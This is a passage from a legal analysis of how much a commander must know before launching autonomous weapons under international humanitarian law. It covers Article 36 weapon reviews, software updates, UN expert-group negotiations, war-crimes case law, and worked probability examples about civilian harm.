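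Supporters could reply that engineers can run a machine through thousands of simulated attacks, whereas nobody can put a soldier through the same ambush a thousand times. This is an advantage when the tests resemble the battle. When they do not, shared understanding may be worth more, because it gives a soldier some idea of what to do in a situation the training never covered.

Soldiers and autonomous weapons also differ legally. The law of war binds each soldier as well as the officer, so a soldier who sees that the supposed radar belongs to a hospital has a personal duty not to fire, and the officer's foresight is not the last safeguard. But defenders of autonomous weapons insist that a weapon has no duties and makes no judgements. Wood holds that it only executes a process. The British delegate made a similar point at the UN expert group's final session, according to the transcript, *Group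 of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026): "It is not the system that exercises judgment, it is the human."

If that is right, all judgement must happen before launch unless someone supervises the munitions in flight. The commander would need to know more about a munition than about a soldier, because the munition cannot correct the commander's mistake. Supporters cannot easily claim both that weapons are mere tools and that commanders may tolerate their unpredictability as they tolerate a soldier's.

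### When the commander does not know enough

Supporters say that a commander who cannot estimate the danger to civilians must not attack. Schmitt holds that where civilians and military targets are close together, nobody may use a weapon that cannot distinguish between them. Wood expects less predictable weapons to have fewer lawful uses. A commander who released the 20 munitions over a town, with no idea how often they would strike civilian transmitters, would therefore break existing law.

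This answer defeats the claim that the law fails to cover unpredictable weapons, but its supporters must also accept much of premise 2. They deny that the commander must foresee the weapon's behaviour in detail, but if a lack of knowledge can make an attack unlawful, a lawful attack requires some knowledge. The ICRC takes much the same position on particular attacks.

Schmitt, Wood and the ICRC would probably agree about the crowded town and the empty sea. They are more likely to disagree about cases in between, such as a thinly populated area where the tests were good but the enemy has since acquired a new jammer. They also differ over which weapons are too unpredictable to use anywhere. Schmitt considers a weapon unlawful in itself only if it has no lawful use in the circumstances for which it was intended, and a lawful use in an empty desert is enough. The ICRC would prohibit a weapon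 everywhere if its design prevents any user from foreseeing its effects.

The rule "do not attack" protects civilians only if commanders recognise how little they know. A commander under fire whose weapon has passed legal review has strong reasons to believe it is good enough. The word "reasonable" does not specify how recent the tests must be or which enemy countermeasures they must cover.

Anderson and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They suspect that when an autonomous weapon operates among civilians, the duty to take precautions may be the hardest to satisfy, because planners cannot easily anticipate the conditions the weapon will meet. They suggest that an international document could explain what information commanders must have, and what questions they must ask, before using such a weapon. Their model is the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber warfare written by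 independent experts, though they want governments to have a larger role. They would let the rules develop from practice, because they fear that early treaty negotiations would lock governments into rigid positions.

### The American and Russian positions

Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States have opposed a new binding agreement because they say existing law is enough. In a September 2020 statement to the UN expert group, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the United States called the application of the law of war to these weapons a "foundational premise", but accepted that "much more work can be done" on the law. In another statement that month, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), it argued that the technology could help armed forces comply with the law. Schmitt similarly warns that a ban could deprive commanders of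 a way to reduce the risk to civilians in some attacks.

Russian officials have mostly argued against new restrictions. In October 2026 Oleg Postnikov, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, said that Moscow saw no grounds for an immediate ban, according to the state broadcaster RT's *Russia sees no grounds for an immediate ban on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 16 November, as the convention's review conference opened in Geneva, Konstantin Vorontsov said that Russia did not consider additional restrictions necessary, according to AiF's *Russia does not consider new restrictions on combat robots necessary* (2026). In RT's account that day, Russia considered further restrictions premature, which leaves more room for rules later.

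These general positions do not settle how much a commander must know. A government could consistently hold that existing law is enough and that it forbids releasing the munitions over the town. The dispute in Geneva was largely about whether to write new rules. At one point, Løvold reports, the draft described an instrument that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". By the end, after Russian objections, the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had also disappeared. The parties gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They decide by consensus, so either country can block it.

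## The view that repeated reviews can supply the knowledge

On a third view, armed forces can learn enough about what a weapon will do by testing and reviewing it for as long as they use it. Supporters accept premise 2, that a commander needs this knowledge to attack lawfully, but deny premise 3, that nobody can have it when the enemy adapts. Perhaps nobody knows how the weapon will behave on the day the enemy switches on a new jammer, but engineers can find out, and reviewers can pass the answer to commanders.

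The radar example shows how quickly evidence can narrow the doubt. Suppose that the engineers see a 90 per cent chance that the new jammer makes no difference, in which case a munition attacks a civilian transmitter on one pass in 1,000. They see a 10 per cent chance that the jammer confuses the software, which raises the rate to one pass in five. The munitions then make ten passes over transmitters. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new odds. If no pass ends in an attack, the chance that the jammer confuses the software falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent:

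0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ÷ (0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰) ≈ 0.012

If exactly one pass ends in an attack, the chance rises to about 75 per cent. In both cases, the commander who plans the next mission knows far more than the first commander did. If engineers have captured a jammer, they can make the ten passes on a test range, where a mistake harms nobody.

In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik (2025) bases a scheme for armed forces on this kind of reasoning. Kwik accepts that the first accident may be unavoidable and mainly wants to prevent the same accident from happening again.

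### What goes wrong at each step of a review

Article 36 does not prescribe a method of review. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a state may use a standing committee, a temporary one or a single official. Even a commander with a legal adviser may conduct a review, though Buchan doubts that they would have the technical knowledge to review complex AI. Reviewers first ask whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon and, if none does, whether a general rule does. They need test data, a description of the weapon and an account of its expected use. They can then approve the weapon with conditions, which the armed forces turn into instructions. Software that changes causes problems at each of these steps.

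The description has to cover everything critical to an attack, including sensors and programs. For the munitions in the radar example, it would include the software that scores signals and the threshold of 0.80 for attacking. When engineers rewrite part of a program, they can describe what they changed. Retraining a neural network is harder to describe because it alters a very large number of internal values, called weights, that nobody chose individually. If the munitions learn in use, all 20 start with the same program, but each may be running a different one by the end of the hour.

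Reviewers then consider the expected use. They traditionally asked whether a weapon was indiscriminate or needlessly cruel by nature, and left the selection of targets to commanders. An autonomous weapon performs part of that selection itself, so the Australian weapons-law specialist Damian Copeland argues for a functional approach, in which reviewers assess each function that performs a task the law of war regulates, such as telling lawful from unlawful targets. Reviewers would assess how the munitions classify signals separately from how they navigate. They would also have to decide how well the machine must perform. Some specialists would accept a trained person's performance as the minimum, while others would set the standard for each function by the consequences of its failure.

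The functional approach should make updates easier to handle, but only if the functions are separate. In that case, if engineers change only the navigation software, the earlier results on classification still apply. If one neural network does both jobs, retraining it to navigate better may also change what it classifies as a radar.

Test data describe the version that the engineers tested. For reviewers to be 95 per cent confident that a munition attacks a civilian transmitter on fewer than one pass in 1,000, the engineers need about 3,000 consecutive passes without an attack, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. After retraining, they have to start counting again unless they have good reason to think the old results still apply. If the software learns in use, even the count is questionable, because the program changes between the first pass and the last. Buchan adds that a good test record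 without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement".

Buchan illustrates conditional approval with a driverless vehicle armed with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians well when driving slowly over firm ground in good weather, but much less well when driving fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of suitable conditions. Where experts cannot show that the AI is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan would consider stricter conditions, such as purely defensive use or direct human control throughout. If engineers later retrain the vehicle on recordings from rough ground, it may improve there and get worse elsewhere. The old checklist would then rule out conditions that have become safe and allow some that no longer are.

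Finally, the armed forces write the conditions into rules of engagement and operating procedures. Buchan cites a March 2023 meeting where some experts wanted users and their lawyers to know exactly which conditions, including threats, a review had covered. This matters most when the software changes often, because a commander may follow the manual faithfully while the munitions run a newer version than it describes. The manual also cannot describe criteria that a munition learns during a mission.

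### Freezing the software and approving a range of conditions

The simplest solution is to freeze the software before release. Engineers can keep training a copy in the laboratory, but the munitions receive a new version only after reviewers approve it. The weapon in the field then matches the one engineers tested, as an artillery shell does.

Kwik acknowledges that a frozen program cannot adjust when an opponent adapts. Its performance can also decline, for example because the season changes or the enemy adopts a new tactic. Freezing therefore removes the uncertainty about what the program is, but commanders still face most of the uncertainty about the conditions it will meet.

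A second fix addresses part of the remaining problem. Reviewers can limit their approval of the munitions to a stated range of conditions, such as certain software versions, kinds of radar and types of jamming. The commander then has to judge only whether today's conditions are among those the engineers tested, rather than whether the munitions are predictable in general.

That question is much easier, provided the commander has the information to answer it. Anyone can look up the software version, but the commander may not know the type of jamming, because the enemy has every reason to hide a new jammer until the attack begins. Engineers could program the munitions to hold fire when the signals are unlike any in the tests, but someone would then have to show that the munitions detect unfamiliar signals reliably.

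For software that learns in use, the approval has to cover behaviour as well as conditions. Reviewing such a weapon only after it has fought would defeat the purpose of Article 36, so each review would have to cover how the weapon behaves now and everything it could plausibly learn before the next one. Engineers can make this manageable by restricting what the software may learn. For example, they might let it find better routes around jamming but not loosen the criteria for attacking. That restriction is hard to write, because fixing the attack threshold at 0.80 would not be enough if learning could raise a civilian transmitter's score from 0.78 to 0.81.

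Individual learning also multiplies the work of review. If each of the 20 munitions learns from its own experience, reviewers have to examine each one before its next flight, and a large force could contain thousands of different programs. When a munition explodes on its target, whatever it learned is lost unless it has already passed that on to others.

### What should trigger a new review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, so lawyers have to decide when a change makes an old weapon new. Buchan thinks a material change does. If a state modifies software that passively defends its own networks so that it pursues attackers into their networks, the state must hold a new review. Making a drone lighter to save fuel does not require one. Buchan concludes that states need not review AI weapons continuously. Australia's 2024 guide goes further, extending reviews of autonomous weapons to their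 whole life, including their time in service. British policy since 2016 has been to review a system again after any change in its use or capability.

The UN expert group spent part of its final session discussing which adjective should describe a modification's impact on a weapon. Its December 2025 draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), called for action on modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. By September 2026 delegates were discussing the word "substantial". Mexico shared concerns that Belgium and others had raised about it, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. Mozambique and the United Kingdom preferred "material", which the British delegate called more familiar to people who conduct legal reviews. The next day the chair presented a revised draft that used "material" throughout. According to the United Nations transcript,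 the chair explained that words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous.

None of the three words has an agreed measure. Buchan treats "significant" and "material" as almost interchangeable. In ordinary usage, though, "substantial" suggests a question about how large a change is, while "material" suggests a question about whether it could alter the reviewers' conclusion. "Significant" can mean either. The difference matters most for nonlinear software. Applied to the munitions, the likeliest readings are these:

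| What changes | "Substantial" | "Significant" | "Material" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers fit a lighter casing to save fuel | No new review | No new review | No new review |
| Retraining raises a civilian transmitter's score from 0.78 to 0.81 | Could escape review, because the change is small | Arguable | New review, because the munition would now attack the transmitter |
| Engineers add military vehicles to the target profile | New review | New review | New review |
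| The enemy introduces a new jammer and the software stays the same | No new review | No new review | No new review |

Of the three words, "material" best covers small changes with serious effects, but reviewers cannot tell whether a change is material from a list of what the engineers did. They learn that the transmitter's score has passed the threshold only if someone tests the new version on that kind of signal. A state that applies the word properly therefore needs a quick test after every update to decide whether a full review is due.

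The last row of the table shows a larger gap, which a different adjective would not close. All three versions concern development or modification of the weapon. The enemy's new jammer does not modify the weapon, although it may do more than any update to make the old test results useless.

The US Defense Department has a broader trigger. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which Kwik quotes, requires senior officials to approve a variant of an approved weapon again if its algorithms, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures, among other things, "substantially differ" from what they approved before. On a natural reading, an updated munition meant for use against an unfamiliar jammer would need new approval. It is less clear whether an unmodified munition would. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard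 AI Research and its Applications*, object that the directive neither defines a substantial update nor indicates how often officials should re-evaluate software that engineers retrain or that keeps learning.

Some delegations in Geneva wanted to delete the paragraph on modified weapons. Ukraine, Spain, Peru and Panama defended it, and Ukraine and Spain called it a safeguard. But according to the United Nations, Türkiye stated for the record that it understands the elements to create no new legal obligations. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked governments to use the draft's measures, including reviews, as the basis for legal rules. For now, each state decides what counts as a new weapon.

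### Learning from accidents

Sometimes people discover something that was true all along, without any change in the weapon or the enemy. In a hypothetical example from Kwik, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a pattern in the region's traditional clothing confuses the software when seen from a certain angle. The developers had tested the drones on local clothing, but never on that pattern from that angle. Several platoons have similar accidents, and each may think its own was an isolated malfunction.

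Most rules on repeated reviews would not apply, because nobody has modified the drones. Kwik wants discoveries of this kind to trigger a new review as well. An approval would be provisional, based on what reviewers could reasonably know when they gave it. The armed forces would collect information about how the weapon performs instead of waiting for complaints, and reviewers could restrict or withdraw the approval at once. For example, they might ban the drones from regions where people wear such clothing. Belgium's military rules already include a similar requirement to return a weapon to the reviewers if relevant new information appears after they have finished. Kwik presents this as a rule for the development stage, but its wording is broad enough to cover weapons in service.

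Kwik doubts that formal reviews could respond within the month, so commanders have to act sooner. Platoons would report accidents to one another as well as to their superiors, and someone would see the pattern by putting the reports together. The commanders would then know that the drones had repeatedly misidentified local civilians, but not why. One might stop using the drones, another might send them only where surveillance has found no local civilians, and a third might keep them for defence in places without civilians. Kwik considers all three responses reasonable. It would be unreasonable to guess that the civilians' clothing is the cause and release the drones wherever nobody is wearing such clothing, even though the guess happens to be nearly right.

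The same principle would apply to the munitions. If they strike two civilian transmitters of the same model under the new jamming, the commander should assume that any civilian transmitter in the area might be at risk, not just others of that model, until engineers find the cause.

Repeated reviews depend on learning what the weapon actually hit. Kwik cites research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, which found that the American armed forces devote too few resources to collecting information after strikes and that the information is often incomplete. Assessments after an attack tend to cover whether it achieved its military aim, and much less often what happened to civilians.

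Incomplete reports can make a weapon look safer than it is. In the calculation above, ten passes without an attack reduced the chance of confused software from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the armed forces notice only one in four attacks on civilian transmitters, ten passes without a reported attack reduce that chance only to about 6 per cent. A commander who assumed that every attack was reported would underestimate the chance about fivefold.

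Kwik suggests that weapons could help by logging what they sense and do, as flight recorders do in aircraft. This suits drones that return, but a loitering munition destroys its log when it strikes. If it tries to transmit the log first, the same jamming that caused a mistake may also block the transmission.

The first attack is also a problem. If some knowledge comes only from use, the first commander has to act without it, and reviewers have to approve a weapon that later evidence may show to be unlawful. Kwik admits that this is in tension with Article 36, but thinks it fits the spirit of the law if reviewers are reasonably convinced on the information available. That may be enough for reviewers, but the first commander still has to judge a particular attack without any previous success in similar conditions to rely on.

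Armed forces could start where mistakes are least likely to harm civilians, for example by using the munitions against warships in empty sea. They would learn how the software handles the enemy's jammers, but very little about how it responds to civilian transmitters, because there are none in the area. The safest places to gather experience are often those that reveal least about the danger to civilians, so armed forces would have to learn the rest from test ranges and simulations.

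### Few states hold reviews, and most keep them secret

Even if repeated reviews work, few commanders can count on them. More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. Others may do so without saying so. Buchan knows of only two states outside the Protocol that review new weapons, Israel and the United States. Ukraine's delegate told the UN expert group that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some inside it have none.

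Even if reviews can produce the knowledge, this practical objection means that many commanders would go without it. States that buy their weapons abroad are in an especially weak position. They must conduct their own review rather than rely on assurances from the seller or another government. To review a neural network properly, they may need training data and test results that the manufacturer would rather keep to itself, and they would need them again after each update.

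Scaling up would also take people and equipment away from other tasks, as Kwik acknowledges, because it requires permanent review bodies, reporting networks and investigations after every attack. Kwik presents the scheme as best practice, since a duty to keep reviewing weapons after adoption is hard to find in the wording of Article 36.

States that do hold reviews usually keep the results secret for national security. Armed forces can still share the results with their commanders, but outsiders can't check whether the reviews are rigorous, and Buchan reports doubts about whether some states really conduct them. Few people can therefore examine the evidence behind a government's assurance that its commanders know enough. France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures, and the United Kingdom sees voluntary exchanges as a way to build confidence. Such exchanges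 can show that a state has a sensible procedure, but they reveal little about how a particular munition responds to a particular jammer.

Secrecy can also slow learning. If two allies use the same munition and one discovers that it attacks civilian transmitters, the other urgently needs to know. Kwik's scheme requires reports to move quickly between platoons in one army. Sharing them between countries, or with a private manufacturer, would be harder, because a report about a weakness could also help the enemy.

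### Whether reviewers can keep up with a war

The most serious objection is that an enemy may adapt faster than the reviews can keep up. A lesson about the clothing in Kwik's example remains true because the clothing doesn't change, but an enemy who notices that the munitions now ignore one kind of false signal can switch to another.

Whether repeated reviews can give commanders enough knowledge depends on how long the reviews take and how often the enemy changes its methods. Suppose the armed forces need ten days to notice a new form of jamming, test the munitions against it and issue new instructions. If the enemy changes its jamming every 30 days, commanders have up-to-date results for 20 days out of 30. If the enemy changes it every ten days, each set of results is out of date by the time commanders receive it. Repeated reviews of the same weapon by the same reviewers can therefore disprove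 premise 3 when the enemy adapts slowly but not when it adapts quickly.

Testing alone could take up much of that time. Suppose engineers fly 20 munitions on a range and each makes ten passes an hour over a transmitter. The 3,000 passes they need would take 15 hours for one type of jamming and 150 hours, or more than six days, for ten types. That may be acceptable for an update every few months, but it is too slow for a program that engineers retrain every night. Engineers would then have to rely on far fewer test flights, on older results or on simulation, and reviewers would have to decide how far to trust each.

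The lawyers' part is easier to shorten. They could settle in advance which test results would allow an update to go ahead. Engineers would run the agreed tests on each new version and go back to the lawyers only if a result was unexpected. Reviewers could also approve several frozen versions before a campaign, each for different kinds of jamming, and let the commander choose among them. Both measures work only for changes that someone foresaw, so an unexpected enemy tactic would still require new tests.

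In the days when the old results no longer apply and the new ones are not ready, the commander must rely on reasonable judgement, as Schmitt and Wood would recommend anyway. But repeated reviews make "reasonable" more precise. Good records make it possible to establish which version the munitions were running, which jammers the engineers had tested and whether reports of mistakes had reached headquarters. Kwik argues that once such warnings exist, a commander who continues as before acts unreasonably.

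This makes the protection of civilians depend heavily on the willingness of armed forces to stop using a weapon. A munition that the enemy has learned to confuse may still destroy radars on most of its flights, and the commander may have nothing else that can reach them. Armed forces would have to ground it while engineers test it, perhaps in the middle of an offensive, because of two or three reported incidents that might turn out to have another cause.

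## What the law requires a commander to know

A commander who reads two or three such reports has to decide whether the next mission would still be lawful. Supporters of the three views disagree about this partly because they think the same rules require different amounts of knowledge. No treaty lists what a commander must know before releasing an autonomous weapon. Lawyers have to infer it from rules that forbid attacks with certain effects, because nobody can obey such a rule without some idea of what the effects will be.

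The most important of these rules are in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I. Much of their content is also customary law, which binds states that never joined the Protocol. The United States, for example, accepts as customary law the duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

### What each rule requires

| Rule | What someone must know | Who | When |
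|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51(4), on indiscriminate attacks | Whether the attack has a specific military objective, and whether its users can direct the weapon there and limit its effects | The text names nobody, so the rule binds the attacking side and everyone acting for it | When choosing the weapon and launching the attack |
| Article 51(5)(b), on excessive civilian harm | The civilian harm to expect, and the concrete and direct military advantage to anticipate | The text names nobody here either | Before the attack |
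| Article 57(2)(a), on precautions | Whether the target is military, which weapons and methods would endanger civilians least, and whether the harm would be excessive | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" | While planning and deciding |
| Article 57(2)(b), on cancelling or suspending | Whether it has become apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive | The text names nobody; in practice, anyone who can stop the attack | Until the strike |

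What Article 51(4) requires depends largely on the meaning of "specific". Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draw on a workshop of 27 legal experts in November 2022. Lawyers have traditionally taken a specific military objective to be one person or object that the attackers have identified. Some of the experts thought it could also be a class of objects, such as tanks. Others objected that Article 51(5)(a) forbids attackers to treat several separate objectives as one.

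On the broad reading, the radar commander needs to know what kind of object the munitions will strike and in what area. On the narrow reading, that is not enough, however well engineers have tested the munitions, because nobody has found a particular radar. The United States takes the broad view and has argued that a commander may use an autonomous function to engage specific targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating it.

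The objection based on Article 51(5)(a) is weaker than it looks, because that provision covers only bombardment of separate objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. It is a good reason not to treat a town full of radars as a single target, but it does not apply to radars scattered over empty country.

Article 51(4) also covers weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The experts agreed that a "predictably unpredictable" weapon would be unlawful, and several gave the example of one that targets everything that moves. But the user of that weapon knows what it will do. The experts did not agree on the harder case of a munition whose response to a new jammer nobody knows. At least a few doubted that unpredictability alone could make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, because the acceptable amount of unpredictability depends on where and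 how the weapon is used.

Article 51(5)(b) requires a commander to know about both harm and advantage. With ordinary explosive weapons, lawyers mostly argue about how far a commander must foresee indirect harm, such as a hospital losing its electricity. Bruun and colleagues point out that with an autonomous weapon the direct effects are also uncertain, since the user may not know what it will hit.

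The commander's calculation also depends on what counts as one attack. The United States has argued that a single firing may be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon may not be an attack. Some of the SIPRI experts held that every shot is an attack. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander weighs all the harm that 20 munitions might do against the value of a gap in the enemy's air defences. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander weighs the harm around each radar against the value of that radar, which may be much less than the value of the gap.

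The American position also raises a timing problem. If an attack began only when a munition dived, the duty to weigh its effects could arise when nobody was watching. A person would still have to weigh those effects at activation, whether or not the attack legally began then.

### Who has to know what

Article 57 uses the plural "those who plan or decide". Bruun and colleagues found wide agreement that several people may share the duty to take precautions. The United States describes a chain of command in which one commander decides whether a precaution is feasible and another unit carries it out, for example by delivering a warning. The person who releases the munitions therefore need not have gathered all the information personally.

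At the workshop, the experts listed at least six kinds of information that a user should have. In the radar example, the commander's position would be roughly this:

| What the user should know | In the radar example |
|---|---|
| Which people or objects the weapon could strike | Air-defence radars, and any civilian transmitter that resembles one closely enough |
| What influences whether and when it strikes | How closely a signal resembles a radar's, and the threshold of 0.80 for attacking |
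| What in the surroundings could affect it | Jammers and decoys, some of them perhaps unknown |
| How and when the user can intervene | Possibly not at all, if jamming cuts the radio link |
| Facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful | Up to 50 civilians near the transmitters, and the value of a gap in the air defences |
| The risk of error, malfunction and misidentification | Measured for the jamming that engineers have tested, unknown for the rest |

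The engineers may know the scores and intelligence officers may know where the transmitters are, but dividing the work does not reduce how much they must know between them. If troops report a new kind of jamming in the morning, someone has to work out whether the jamming could raise a transmitter's score above the threshold, and tell the commander before launch.

Several experts argued that the law cannot require users to have deep technical knowledge of a weapon's programming. Bruun and colleagues accept this but think users need some technical knowledge, because the decision to deploy the weapon may depend on it. The commander has to know that jamming can change the neural network's score, but not how the network computes it.

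Article 57 also applies after launch, and states disagree about what it requires when nobody is supervising the weapon. Some say the duty to cancel or suspend an attack requires a person to be involved while the weapon applies force. Germany has argued that this is not always necessary, because a weapon may deactivate itself and users may rely on it if they have "sufficient assurance" that it will act foreseeably once activated. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, written with long-range weapons in mind, advises attackers who cannot see their target to be even more careful.

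The German position helps a commander only if the weapon behaves foreseeably. A commander who can watch the munitions and call them back may launch with some doubts and act on what the sensors show. Without a radio link, the commander can't intervene after launch and so has to settle those doubts beforehand.

### The reasonable commander

Courts have judged commanders by what they could have known at the time. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for devastating the Norwegian province of Finnmark. As his troops retreated from the Red Army in late 1944, they forced out the inhabitants and burned their homes to deny shelter to the Soviet forces they expected to follow. The Soviet forces did not pursue them as feared. The tribunal convicted Rendulic on other charges but acquitted him on this one. It accepted that the destruction might look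 unnecessary in hindsight, but found that a commander could honestly have judged it necessary as things appeared at the time.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a more demanding test in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

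A commander who never opened the test report on autonomous munitions might honestly believe that they were safe, but a reasonably well-informed person would have opened it. The Rendulic judgment does not fully protect that commander either, because the tribunal expected commanders to consider all the factors and possibilities before deciding.

Neither case involved doubt about what the commander's own weapon would do. Rendulic misjudged the enemy's plans but knew that fire would destroy a wooden house. Galić's forces used mortars and snipers, whose effects on a crowded city were well known. The judgments show that a commander may be wrong about the situation and still act lawfully. Applying them to a commander who is unsure what the munitions will attack extends them, but the extension is natural because the Galić test covers all the available information and makes no exception for information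 about the weapon.

Both tribunals were also deciding whether to punish a person. Under the Galić judgment, a conviction for a disproportionate attack requires that the accused acted wilfully and knew the circumstances that made excessive casualties foreseeable. An attack can break the Protocol without meeting this requirement, so a commander needs to consider more than whether a court would convict. For the same reason, some of the SIPRI experts warned against importing intent and knowledge from criminal law into the rules on attacks.

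Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, applies the reasonableness standard to autonomous weapons in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). In his view, the law requires commanders to make a reasonable assessment in good faith from the information they have "or reasonably should have", and does not make them liable for all harm to civilians. The phrase "reasonably should have" means that a commander cannot benefit from staying ignorant. It also partly resolves the "known unknowns" paradox, because a commander may be excused for not foreseeing one strange failure, but not for ignoring a known gap in the tests.

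Bruun and colleagues found a similar idea in how states discuss accidents. An unintended strike on civilians is generally not a violation if nobody intended or foresaw the malfunction or mistake and the attacker took enough care. States have not agreed how much care is enough. They also use "accident", "malfunction", "technical error" and "unintended engagement" without clarifying whether they mean the same thing. If a munition attacks a transmitter because jamming has raised the transmitter's score, the munition has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, so whether the strike counts as an accident depends mainly on the care taken beforehand.

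### What "feasible" means

The Protocol does not define "feasible". Two protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, on mines and on incendiary weapons, describe feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Bruun and colleagues say the relevant circumstances include the advantage sought, the danger to the attacker's own forces, the nature of the target, the technical features of the weapon and the other means available.

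Feasibility therefore depends partly on time. If the radar commander learns of a new jammer six hours before the mission, there is no time for new test flights. But the commander can ask the engineers whether they have recorded anything similar, and may be able to send a reconnaissance drone to see which civilian transmitters are switched on. With six weeks, test flights may be feasible, and skipping them would be hard to defend. According to the ICRC's commentary, an attacker with even slight doubt about a target must seek more information.

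Some of this knowledge depends on design choices made years earlier. If engineers built the munitions without a way to recall them, recall is not feasible during an attack. Some of the SIPRI experts therefore thought that developers must preserve the user's ability to suspend an attack. Others regarded such safeguards as features that the commander must consider when choosing a weapon. On this second view, lacking them does not make a weapon unlawful, but the commander may be able to use it in fewer places.

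The duties to verify the target and to choose the least harmful means require a commander to do what is "feasible", but the duty to refrain from an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm has no such qualifier. A commander who has done everything feasible to learn about the new jammer has met the duty to seek information, but the attack is still unlawful if the available evidence points to excessive harm.

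### What "expected" means

In everyday speech, people expect what they think will probably happen. In statistics, an expected loss is the average of all possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. The treaty does not say which meaning applies, and the two differ greatly for rare disasters.

Simplify the radar example so that a mission by the 20 munitions either harms no civilian or kills all 50 people near the transmitters. Suppose that tests show that 2 per cent of missions go wrong. The statistical expected loss is one death per mission:

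0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 0 = 1

In the everyday sense of "expect", the commander expects no deaths, because 98 missions in 100 harm nobody. That reading gives an odd result when the commander repeats the mission. The chance of at least one disaster in 35 missions is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51 per cent. The commander could therefore launch each mission expecting no harm, even though at least one of the 35 was more likely than not to end in disaster.

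A very cautious lawyer might go to the other extreme and count all 50 deaths because they are foreseeable. The commander would then have to treat a one-in-a-million danger like a near certainty, and hardly any attack near civilians would be possible. Using the average avoids both results. It also fits the way the rule balances harm against advantage, since commanders discount an advantage that they may not achieve. But it is an interpretation, and the expected loss is the same for a mission that always kills one person and a mission that kills 50 people one time in 50, though a commander may reasonably care about the difference.

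There is no formula for weighing deaths against military advantage. The judges in the Galić case concluded that shelling a crowd of about 200 people, including many children, at a football match where soldiers were also present would clearly be excessive, but they did not set a ratio. A commander can weigh the figure of one expected death against the military advantage, but the figure alone does not determine whether the attack would be excessive.

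To estimate the expected loss from a weapon's errors, a commander needs to know both its error rate and what is in the area. Trumbull imagines an armed drone that recognises 99 per cent of enemy armoured vehicles but also attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. If each bus carries 30 children and an attack would kill them all, each bus it detects adds three expected deaths. An empty bus parked at night adds none, although it is still a civilian object. Trumbull concludes that commanders can sometimes use such a weapon lawfully without knowing when or where it will strike.

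That conclusion is sound, but Trumbull's drone has a known error rate of one in ten. Trumbull calls this uncertainty, though for the question here it is a measured risk. In the radar case, the enemy's new jammer may have made the commander's measured error rate useless.

### Can a commander weigh a range?

Now suppose the engineers can say only that the failure rate is between 0 and 20 per cent. The expected loss is then between zero (0 × 50) and ten (0.20 × 50) deaths per mission. Bruun and colleagues note that the law of war sets no maximum failure rate, so the commander cannot look up whether 20 per cent is too high. Can the commander lawfully weigh an expected loss of zero to ten deaths against the military advantage?

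Supporters of reasonable judgement would say yes, because commanders rarely have exact figures and a range is still information. If the commander judges the gap in the air defences to be worth as many as ten expected deaths, the attack is proportionate anywhere in the range. If the gap is worth only four expected deaths, the attack is proportionate as long as the failure rate is no higher than 8 per cent (4 ÷ 50 = 0.08). The commander then needs to judge only whether the rate is likely to exceed 8 per cent. A report from the engineers that the jammer resembles an older, harmless model could be enough for a reasonable decision.

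Those who think that commanders cannot know enough would say no. To expect something, a person needs some idea of which outcomes are more likely, and a bare range provides none. From the same evidence, one commander could settle on one death and another on nine, and each could call the figure reasonable. A rule that accepted both figures would not restrain either commander. They would add that the upper limit may be unreliable. If the 20 per cent comes from tests against older jammers, the true rate under the new one could be higher, and the only certain limit is 50 deaths. Releasing the munitions would then resemble the blind firing that the ICRC describes.

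The first answer is convincing when the evidence supports the upper limit and the advantage would justify harm at that limit. Article 51(5)(b) does not require a commander to narrow a range when doing so would not change the result. The second answer is stronger when the advantage would justify four deaths but the evidence allows for as many as ten. Taking the midpoint of five would not help, because five is no likelier than any other figure unless there is evidence for it.

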